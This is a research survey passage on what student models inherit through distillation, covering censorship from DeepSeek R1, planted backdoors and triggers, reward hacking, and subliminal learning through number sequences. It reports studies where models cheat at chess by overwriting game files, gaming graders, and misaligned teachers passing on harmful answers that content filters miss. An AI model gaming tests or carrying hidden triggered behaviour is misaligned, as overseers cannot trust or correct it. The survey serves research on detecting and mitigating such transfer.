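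People disagree about what a copier can achieve with text alone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a teacher's answers raise a new model's capabilities and that a developer can target specific skills by choosing its questions. The R1 students are evidence for this, since they learned from text and came close to their teacher in maths. But that text included R1's complete reasoning traces, and commercial developers usually hide their models' traces from customers.

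An older study supports the sceptics. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but on benchmarks the models closed little or none of the gap, except on the kinds of task that the training answers covered. They had learned ChatGPT's style but very little of its knowledge. The study predates reasoning models and used weaker base models and less data than a large company has now, so it probably underestimates what a well-funded copier could do in 2026. Its finding about narrow tasks agrees with CNAS that copiers get the skills they ask about.

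The Qwen3 results suggest a rough size for the disadvantage. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0 on AIME 2024 after training on its teachers' text. Further training with the teacher's scores for every token, called on-policy distillation, raised this to 74.4. A copier can't get those scores from a commercial model, but it can train on the text and then use its own reinforcement learning. That raised the same model's score from 55.0 to 67.6, with ten times as much computation as on-policy distillation. On these figures, copying from text gives a company a good start, but the company needs skill and computing power to gain the remaining capability. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that the result depends on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computation it can afford.

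A copier also learns only from the public student's outputs. If a developer's hidden teacher can break into software, but the public student can't or a classifier blocks it from doing so, the copier has few examples to learn from. General coding ability is harder to withhold, because customers pay for it. The Forum warns that a copy can have strong coding skills but little or none of the original's safety training.

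These routes can combine, so a skill could pass from an unreleased model to a public Claude or GPT model, then through copied answers to a Chinese open-weight model, and from that model to an American one such as Nemotron. There is separate evidence for each step, but none that shows a particular skill passing along the whole path. Each step would lose something, especially rare facts and reliability on long tasks. But each company also adds its own data and reinforcement learning, so the last model could be better than the first at the skills its developers worked on.

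## Dispositions that pass through what the teacher visibly says

A student trained on a teacher's answers learns the teacher's apologies, compliments and refusals along with the skill the developer wanted. If the teacher declines to discuss a subject or leaves out awkward facts, the student is trained to do the same.

Political slant and dishonest shortcuts can pass to a student the same way. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports that bias researchers planted in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher spread to a 2-billion-parameter student. Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant satisfies a grading rule's wording but ignores its purpose. The tasks were harmless, but afterwards the model looked for loopholes in new tasks and sometimes gave alarming answers on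 unrelated subjects. A teacher that reward hacks would supply similar examples unless the developer filtered them out.

### How safe R1's students are

DeepSeek's R1 and its six distilled students are the best public test of this route, because anyone can download both the teacher and the students. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the students on a Chinese safety benchmark for the telecoms company China Unicom. One part of the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content, and another measures how often it gives harmful answers to risky questions. Each cell below gives two percentages, the first for an ordinary Qwen or Llama assistant and the second for R1's student of the same size.

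| Student | Risky content recognised | Discrimination recognised | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5 → 54.4 | 50.7 → 38.3 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0 → 66.5 | 61.5 → 36.1 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2 → 76.5 | 66.7 → 64.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6 → 81.9 | 83.5 → 64.8 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7 → 82.1 | 73.5 → 57.0 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
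| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4 → 82.6 | 76.5 → 62.2 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

All six students were worse at recognising discrimination, but four gave fewer harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe. Their baseline weakens that conclusion, because they compared every student with a version that Alibaba or Meta had already trained as an assistant. According to DeepSeek's list of models, five of the six students started from versions without that training, so those five never had the safety behaviour they supposedly lost. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from the assistant version. It got worse at recognising risks, but its rate of harmful answers halved.

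Even a clear decline in a student's refusals would not prove that it had copied R1's weak safeguards, which blocked none of the 50 harmful prompts in a test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train a second student on the same questions with a safer teacher's answers.

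### Whether R1's censorship reached them

Censorship is easier to trace, because R1 censors in a distinctive way. When asked about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square protests, it usually skips its reasoning and gives a stock statement of the Chinese government's position or, less often, refuses to answer.

Studies of the students seem to contradict each other. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors and other companies' models do not, and the six students censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of them. But in *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) gave three of the Qwen students 1,455 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and they refused 25, 32 and 44 percent, with the largest model refusing most. They refused openly harmful requests less often (7, 23 and 26 percent). The Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored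 80.5 on a censorship test described in *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, Perplexity's page for a product it advertises as uncensored.

Differences in how the researchers started the students' answers probably explain most of this conflict. Cyberey and Evans used a prompt that let a student end its reasoning at once. The students did this on 60 to 75 percent of the sensitive prompts and on 3 percent or less of the harmless ones, and almost every refusal came without reasoning. DeepSeek recommends a prompt format that makes the model reason. Nearly all of the few censored answers that Naseh and colleagues found did contain reasoning, as one would expect if their setup required it. A student that has to reason first seems to lose the censorship habit it copied, because R1's censored answers never contained reasoning.

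The prompts also differed. Naseh and colleagues removed prompts that other companies' models flagged as harmful, so some of the refusals that Cyberey and Evans counted may be ordinary caution. But that caution wouldn't explain the missing reasoning, because the same students skipped reasoning on at most 5 percent of harmful prompts.

Qwen is itself a Chinese model and may have contributed some censorship, so Llama is a better test of what came from R1. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student refused questions on Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, all of which the original Llama answered. So R1's censorship reached at least one student that had started without it.

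A small number of censored examples could have been enough to pass on the censorship. DeepSeek says that about 200,000 of the 800,000 training examples were not reasoning problems, including factual questions and questions about the model itself. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored answers were among them. To test how many it would take, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 added answers, the student gave censored answers to 82 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 the figure rose to 95.5 percent. When all 10 answers used the same refusal, it was 98.5 percent, probably because a single sentence is easy to memorise.

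Scores on maths and science hardly changed, so a developer watching only the benchmarks would not have noticed the censorship. It also spread to other Chinese political subjects that were not in the added examples.

### A censored teacher with an uncensored student

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, published on 29 July 2026, reports the opposite outcome. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They work for CTGT, a company that sells AI models to financial firms.

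They measured censorship with 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matches a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Models from four American companies rated each answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the gap within a pair shows whether a model avoids Chinese subjects in particular or hard subjects in general. The researchers ran the teacher on their own machines, so that no hosting company's filter could affect its answers. On the 76 most political pairs, the average gaps were:

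| Model | Sensitive question | Matched question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by V4 Flash | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |

(The gaps come only from pairs with two valid answers, so they can differ slightly from the difference between the averages.)

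The other 76 pairs cover politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan. With these included, the teacher's gap was 32.0, while the student's stayed within 1.5 points of the untouched model's.

CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. Its customers would like to use cheap Chinese models without importing their politics, and it promotes its own low-cost models on the same page. But CTGT also released the questions, judging instructions and code, so others can repeat the test. The narrow training is a more serious limit than the firm's motives. The teacher has hardly any occasion to censor its answers to problems about interest rates and balance sheets. The student also improved just as much when it trained on its own corrected answers, so V4 Flash may have taught it very little. The result is therefore good evidence only about this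 narrow kind of training, not about a general assistant trained on the same teacher's answers to everything.

Most of the difference from R1's students therefore seems to come from the training prompts. In the Taiwan experiment, the student began censoring after training on 10 prompts on the subject, whereas CTGT's student was apparently trained on none.

Keeping a subject out of the prompts is still no guarantee. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama teachers to give the survey answers typical of one group, such as Democrats or Republicans. They then distilled these teachers into small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models using ordinary tasks with no opinion questions, and the students still picked up the preferences. Their students were raw pre-trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, while CTGT's was a large finished assistant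 with settled habits. That may explain the different outcome, though nobody has tested it directly. (Researchers speak of subliminal learning when a trait passes through data that show no sign of it.)

### Traits that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains a model to show only when the prompt contains a particular word or string, called the trigger. Researchers use backdoors to study hidden conditional behaviour because they know exactly what to look for.

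*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary backdoors don't reliably pass to students through clean training data. If no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher's answers never show the behaviour, so the student has nothing to copy. The researchers also designed backdoors that do pass, by building the triggers from words common in the training data.

A teacher's probabilities can pass on more of its dispositions than its text does. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma teachers a backdoor that made them refuse at least 98.5 percent of triggered prompts. None of the students' training prompts contained a full trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7 percent of triggered prompts, compared with 2.2 percent for untouched models. Students trained on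 the teachers' probabilities refused 20 percent on average, and as many as 85.5 percent when the trigger was made of common words such as "name" and "many". With rare strings as triggers, students trained on the probabilities for ordinary questions refused between 6.5 and 46 percent. The researchers trained most of these students only once, so individual figures could change on a second run.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) also trained students partly on probabilities, but found no transfer when the training prompts lacked the trigger. The two studies may disagree less than they appear to, because Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal they had planted. When Mansurov and colleagues tried exact matching, every student scored zero, including the one at 85.5 percent, because the students worded their refusals differently.

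A backdoor can pass easily from teacher to student once triggered prompts enter the training data. When Sumit and colleagues put the string "tq" at the end of 150 of 3,000 prompts, the resulting students refused triggered prompts at least 95 percent of the time. With 60 such prompts, the smallest student didn't learn the backdoor. The researchers also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using answers written by people and the planted refusal. The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well that way, so they had learned most of it from the data. The small Qwen student needed the teacher. It refused about 10 percent of the time without one, 62 percent after training on the teacher's text, and 95 percent when it also had the teacher's probabilities.

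A student's version of a trait can differ from the teacher's. Gemma teachers often refused prompts with "tq" in any position, while their students refused 85 to 88 percent of prompts that ended with it but only 10 to 14 percent of those that had it in the middle. A tester who only put "tq" in the middle of prompts would have concluded that the student did not have the trait.

Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V4, the largest known cases of distillation from unreleased teachers, both learned at least partly from their teachers' probabilities. Signals of this kind passed on hidden behaviour in these small experiments, but nothing suggests that either model had a backdoored teacher.

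### What later training removes

Developers usually train a student further after distillation before releasing it, and this may weaken what it copied. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that always gave the typical Republican answer to one that almost always gave the Democratic one. Further fine-tuning on example answers brought every version to an even balance when 40 to 60 percent of the examples were Democratic. Training on pairs of better and worse answers preserved more of the original preference, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to balance out. When the training included reinforcement learning, no mixture of examples brought some versions to an even balance.

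The researchers trained these preferences in directly, so preferences acquired through distillation may behave differently. But developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which was the least dependable method in this study.

Later training can also hide a trait without removing it. Perplexity's uncensored version of the Llama student scored 0.2 on the company's test, down from 80.5. Rager and colleagues then tested a copy compressed to 8 bits per parameter, a common way to save memory, and found that it refused to discuss ten groups of subjects that the uncompressed model discussed freely. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed the problem, and the company fixed it by April 2025.

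### Teachers that only give marks

A teacher that only scores the student's writing can pass on its habits too. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, studied this with models that solve geometry problems from diagrams. Their teacher had a bad habit of using up its allowance of 1,536 tokens before giving an answer, which happened on 22 percent of problems. One group of students trained on the teacher's written solutions, after the researchers discarded the wrong ones. Another group wrote its own solutions while the teacher scored every token.

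The students trained on filtered text finished 73 to 78 percent of the test problems, compared with 62 to 64 percent for the scored students. The untrained student already finished 65 percent, so these totals could mean only that scoring failed to help. But the scored students did worse than the untrained one only on the 109 problems that the teacher itself left unfinished, where they finished 20 percent and it finished 35 percent. On the other 391, they did slightly better. When the researchers took students trained on filtered text and continued their training with scoring, completion fell from 76 to 62 percent. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the teacher's scores caused the failure, but the pattern fits a student that had acquired the teacher's habit.

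The developer could remove the unfinished solutions from the first group's data. In the second group's training, there was no teacher text to filter.

When the teacher gives only a single mark for each answer, reinforcement learning can amplify a small bias in the marks. It usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a share $p$ of the student's answers flatter the user and the grader gives those answers $b$ extra marks, all else being equal. If training runs to its optimum, the share becomes

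$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{p\,e^{b/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.2$, a bonus of half a mark and $\beta = 0.25$, the share of flattering answers rises from 20 to 65 percent.

Graders have preferences that their developers did not choose. Developers often build a reward model by retraining an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built from Llama with ones built from Gemma. The two groups differed consistently in how they rated values such as freedom and success against values such as love and family, and the researchers traced the difference to the original models. The difference appeared again when they trained their own reward models on the same data. The study does not test whether the bias passes to a student. Still, if a company builds its reward model from an unreleased model, that model's biases could influence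 every student's marks.

### What an inspector of the data could find

Someone with the full training text could find most of what passes through visible answers if they knew what to look for. They would have to search by subject and read the answers, because searching for refusals would not be enough. Of the answers that R1 censored in the *R1dacted* collection, 97.3 percent were stock political statements and only 2.7 percent were refusals. Thirty answers about Taiwan are easy to find in a set of 1,030, but much harder in a set of 800,000 unless the reader already suspects Taiwan.

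Clean samples put only a loose limit on rare behaviour. If a teacher answers $n$ randomly chosen prompts without a bad answer, its true rate of bad answers on such prompts could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. For 800,000 clean answers, that is about one in 270,000. A public model with the same rate and ten million conversations a day could misbehave about 37 times a day. The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones sampled. If the teacher misbehaves only when it has access to a bank account or sees a certain string, a million ordinary questions would not reveal the misbehaviour.

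How much this matters for the student depends on the training method. If the student trains only on the teacher's text, behaviour that never appears in that text mostly doesn't transfer to the student, as the backdoor experiments showed. If it trains on the teacher's probabilities or scores, clean text is much less reassuring. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on identical prompts, with the suspected trigger in several positions, and comparing both with a student trained without the teacher. Only the developer can run that test on an unreleased teacher, and the developer still has to guess the trigger.

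## Dispositions that pass through data showing no sign of them

In July 2025, researchers reported that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences from lists of numbers that show no sign of them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Censored answers and bad advice, by contrast, can be found by reading the teacher's text carefully. The effect matters for unreleased teachers because developers normally filter a teacher's outputs by what the text means.

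### Owls and number sequences

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which Nature published in April 2026. Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, which makes it the teacher. They either fine-tune it or add an instruction to its system prompt, the text a model processes before each conversation. One such instruction begins "You love owls."
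2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers take a fresh copy of the original model, without the trait, and fine-tune it on the remaining numbers. This is the student.
5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

A control student gets the same training, but on numbers from a model with no added trait, to check whether training on numbers alone changes a model's favourite animal.

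The student trained on the owl teacher's output named owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent without that training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Traits also passed through computer code and through worked answers to simple maths problems.

Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful or malicious answers. This time they also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. According to Nature Asia's summary, the student still inherited the misalignment and produced harmful output. Hughes took the headline *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* from one such answer.

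Filters fail here because they check examples one at a time, and no single list of numbers is suspicious. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

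The signal can still be statistically simple. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In small Pythia models, these sequences passed on the teacher's preference 40 to 92 percent as strongly as the teacher's own sequences did. In OLMo models the figure was only 5 to 36 percent. Cloud and colleagues had also found that shuffling a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers sharply reduced the effect. So in some models the student mostly needs to learn which numbers the teacher favours, but in others the order of the numbers matters a great deal.

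### Why imitating any output can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small training step to reduce some loss $L_T$, for example a loss that falls as the model expresses a stronger preference for owls. The student then takes one small training step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Under these conditions, the student's step does not raise $L_T$, and it lowers $L_T$ unless it is at right angles to the teacher's step.

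The proof needs only a first-order approximation. Let $g$ be the gradient of $L_T$ at $\theta_0$, the direction in which the teacher's loss rises fastest. With a small step size $\varepsilon$, the teacher moves to

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \varepsilon g$$

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be a model's outputs on input $x$, and let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs become

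$$f_{\theta_T}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) - \varepsilon J g$$

The student tries to reduce the squared difference $\tfrac12\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_T}(x)\|^2$. At $\theta_0$ the gradient of this loss is about $\varepsilon J^\top J g$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta_S \approx -\eta\,\varepsilon\, J^\top J g$$

To first order, the effect on the teacher's own loss is

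$$g^\top \Delta\theta_S \approx -\eta\,\varepsilon\,\|Jg\|^2 \le 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so imitation never moves the student away from what the teacher was learning. The effect is zero only if the teacher's step did not change its outputs on $x$.

A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why training data unrelated to a trait can still pass it on. Suppose the model's score for "owl" is $2a+b$ and its score for writing the number 7 is $a-b$. The teacher's training raises $a$ by 0.2 and $b$ by 0.1, which raises its owl score by 0.5 and its score for 7 by 0.1. The student is trained only to match the teacher's score for 7. The smallest change that does this raises $a$ by 0.05 and lowers $b$ by 0.05, which also raises the student's owl score by 0.05.

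If the score for 7 were $a-3b$ instead, the teacher's training would lower it by 0.1. The student would match that by lowering $a$ by 0.01 and raising $b$ by 0.03, and its owl score would still rise, by 0.01. The student's owl score rises in both cases because each score depends on the same parameters in the same way in both models.

A student with a different starting point has no such guarantee. If its score for 7 is $a+b$ and its owl score is $b-2a$, training that raises its score for 7 by 0.1 would raise both parameters by 0.05 and lower its owl score by 0.05.

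### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers one tiny step by each model, while real training takes thousands. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, point out that the argument is only local, because the matrix $J$ changes as the student moves, and later steps may no longer point towards the teacher's trait. In their small networks, students learned more as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, but beyond a certain distance they learned less.

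Kitkana and Arora checked the later steps directly in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), using an image experiment designed by Cloud and colleagues. A small teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and has three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The student starts from the same parameters and trains only to match the spare outputs, on images of random noise. Although it never trains on a digit, the student recognised 55 percent of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

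At each step, the researchers compared the student's update with the one that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, but on 78 percent of steps they pointed slightly in the same direction. When the researchers removed this alignment at every step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. In this experiment, at least, the effect described by the theorem persisted and accumulated across steps.

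The theorem gives no minimum size for the effect, which may be too small to notice. It also assumes that training has changed the teacher's parameters. In many of the animal experiments, the teacher differs from the student only in having a system prompt, so their parameters are identical and the theorem does not strictly apply.

The theorem also does not show that transfer between unrelated models is impossible. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share a starting point, because the student needs the same internal structure that turned the teacher's bias into a pattern of numbers. Later experiments contradict the strict form of that claim but support a weaker one.

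### A single direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers teachers given only a system prompt. A language model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to these activations to push the model's behaviour in one direction. Blank and colleagues computed the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal.

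This vector accounted for most of the effect. The student picked up almost none of the preference from the teacher's numbers when the researchers kept the system prompt but cancelled the vector, and picked it up again when they removed the prompt and added the vector. Training also shifted the student's activations in a direction close to the teacher's vector, and reversing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference.

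The account helps explain why some traits pass and others don't. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how strongly each animal's vector could make an untrained model favour that animal. This effect correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the student acquired the preference. Four vectors had no effect on the untrained model, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

It also suggests why the student usually has to be the same model as the teacher. Adding an owl vector changes what a model says about animals, but it also changes which numbers the model chooses, in ways specific to that model. A copy of the model can reproduce those changes by learning the vector. A different model represents owls differently, so its own owl vector would change its numbers in another way. Blank and colleagues found that adding trait vectors to an OLMo model made it worse at predicting numbers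 written by a Qwen model with the same traits.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) applies small-step reasoning to a direction like this one. It divides each training example's push on the student into two parts. The first is larger the more typical the example is of the biased teacher compared with other teachers, while the second can push in either direction. A developer could use the first part to find the most harmful examples, but would need other versions of the teacher for comparison.

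### Skills, triggers and cheating

A fondness for owls is a very simple trait, and one direction may be enough to represent it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits in *Beyond Owls*. In all but one case, they built the teacher and student from the same Qwen model.

The researchers trained one teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words. The teacher then answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed everything related to counting or spelling, which left 11,000 examples. Training on these raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27 to 44 percent, while a control student stayed at 27. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, in both the teacher and the student, the student reached 60 percent, a gain about half as large as its teacher's.

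No system prompt tested raised the original model above 30 percent. The best single steering vector reached 49 percent, but it failed completely on counts higher than those in its training examples. The student still got 11 percent of those right. So Blank and colleagues' account probably explains simple preferences better than skills.

Another teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students trained only on number sequences, yet they answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name from the teacher's training, and never on prompts with a man's name or no name. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that trained on the written numbers alone needed 50 times as much data and reached 17 percent at best. This fits Mansurov and colleagues' finding that a teacher's probabilities pass on a backdoor much more readily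 than its text does.

The most troubling result comes from a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that records the pieces' positions. The researchers steered a teacher until it nearly always cheated, then trained students on number sequences it generated and their probabilities. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for control students. These percentages are rough because each student played only 64 games, but all three students tried to cheat in at least half of theirs.

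On-policy distillation leaves a developer with no teacher text to filter. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students started from the same model as their teacher and trained only on harmless prompts. They still became misaligned, and more so with on-policy distillation than when they trained on text the teacher had written.

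Askin and colleagues also changed the prompts while keeping the teacher the same. The prompts affected how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher determined which kinds of request the misalignment affected most. A developer who inspects only the prompts would therefore miss the more important factor, the teacher.

### Replications and a dispute about method

In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues published a replication that used open-weight models because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning that the original study relied on. They confirmed the effect for animals in Qwen2.5-7B and extended the tests to actors, politicians and sequences of chess moves.

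The effect varied widely. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves passed on traits less well than numbers did.

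Some of the training also damaged the students. Qwen gave a clear answer to questions about its favourite animal roughly 99 percent of the time before training on a biased teacher's numbers, but only about half the time afterwards. A developer might notice that kind of damage without looking for a hidden preference.

A student model that shows no subliminal learning under one training method may show it under another. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) added extra tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the parameters that represent individual tokens. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced it in models that had shown no sign of it under the usual method.

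Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, the fine-tuning method used in most of the experiments. LoRA saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that traits passed best at middling ranks and did not pass at all when every parameter was trained.

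Nief and colleagues found that the prompt also mattered. A student that learned a preference for wolves under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers with that prompt but only 13 percent without it, close to the original 9 percent. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

The effect is clearly not confined to LoRA. If it were, it would matter much less for large developers, which can train all of a model's parameters. Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained every parameter of a small Pythia model with the simplest form of gradient descent, and the digit experiment also trained whole networks. However, Blank and colleagues failed to produce it by full fine-tuning in three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. How strong the effect is when a company retrains a whole large model remains unknown.

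### When teacher and student are different models

IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect disappeared when they trained a Qwen2.5 student on a GPT teacher's data. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with their letter-counting teacher, a Qwen model. A student built from NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5 percent after training on that teacher's answers, and its control scored 9.3 percent. Nemotron could do the task, since it reached 81 percent when they trained it directly on counting.

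Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students on number sequences from teachers with animal preferences. They counted a transfer as clear when a student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
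| Same starting parameters, pre-training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak. A few runs were exceptions, including one in which a student with different starting parameters and a different data order gained 61 points. Many of the strongest results needed long training that also made the Pythia students worse at predicting ordinary text.

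In the table, "starting parameters" means a model's random values before pre-training. Two models that share only those values still go through all of pre-training separately. A teacher and student fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model are much more closely related, so they belong in the top row.

The gap between related and unrelated models was smaller with on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and at the end of training, matched pairs had no consistent advantage. Most of this was easier to explain than the number experiments, because the teacher's probabilities still included a raised chance of "bear" at many positions, even though no animal appeared in the training text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison, the effect dropped sharply between copies of one model and almost vanished between a 160-million-parameter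 teacher and a 410-million-parameter student.

The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. If that pattern held for commercial models, a small public student would acquire little of a much larger teacher's hidden preferences. The experiment covers one preference in one old family of models, so it is only weak evidence.

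Broader prompts give a trait more ways to pass between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (November 2025), Draganov and colleagues used normal-looking text to transfer positive feelings about Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan. At least for Catholicism, a small share of the examples contained overt hints, though a commenter on the post predicted that removing them would make little difference. Ordinary prose can express a mild attitude through its choice of examples and emphasis, which any model can learn. So this effect falls somewhere between a visible slant and a signal that only a copy of the teacher could pick up.

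A trait can pass through text that no teacher wrote. Hu and colleagues used a method called Logit-Linear Selection, in which a model prompted to have a trait scores existing examples and the researchers keep those that best fit the trait. Training on subsets of a public dataset chosen this way made students sycophantic or misaligned, including students from a different model family. The researchers selected for these traits deliberately, but a developer who filters data with an unreleased model could favour the same kinds of example by accident if the model is biased.

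### Detecting and reducing the effect

Hu and colleagues showed that a hidden trait can sometimes be recovered from data even when filters fail. Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that would make the original model produce the suspect data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the prompt it found named the teacher's favourite animal. The method needs the training data and a suitable model, so a developer can use it but an outsider usually can't.

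*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its parameters alone. This could help people who download an open-weight student and have no access to its teacher. The study also found that when an image generator used a student to process its prompts, it more often drew the animal that the student had learned to prefer from number data. Text-only tests could therefore miss some of what a student has acquired. But each of these students had a single planted trait, whereas a commercial model has been trained for months on many things at once.

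To prevent the transfer, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose liminal training, which discourages the student from moving away from its original behaviour early on. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss on the teacher's text. The weight $\lambda$ stays constant for the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The table gives averages over five models and several animals.

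| Training | Rise in preference, from numbers | Rise in preference, from maths reasoning | Gain on maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 points | 3.32 points | 23.0 points |
| Liminal | 0.2 points | 0.85 points | 22.2 points |

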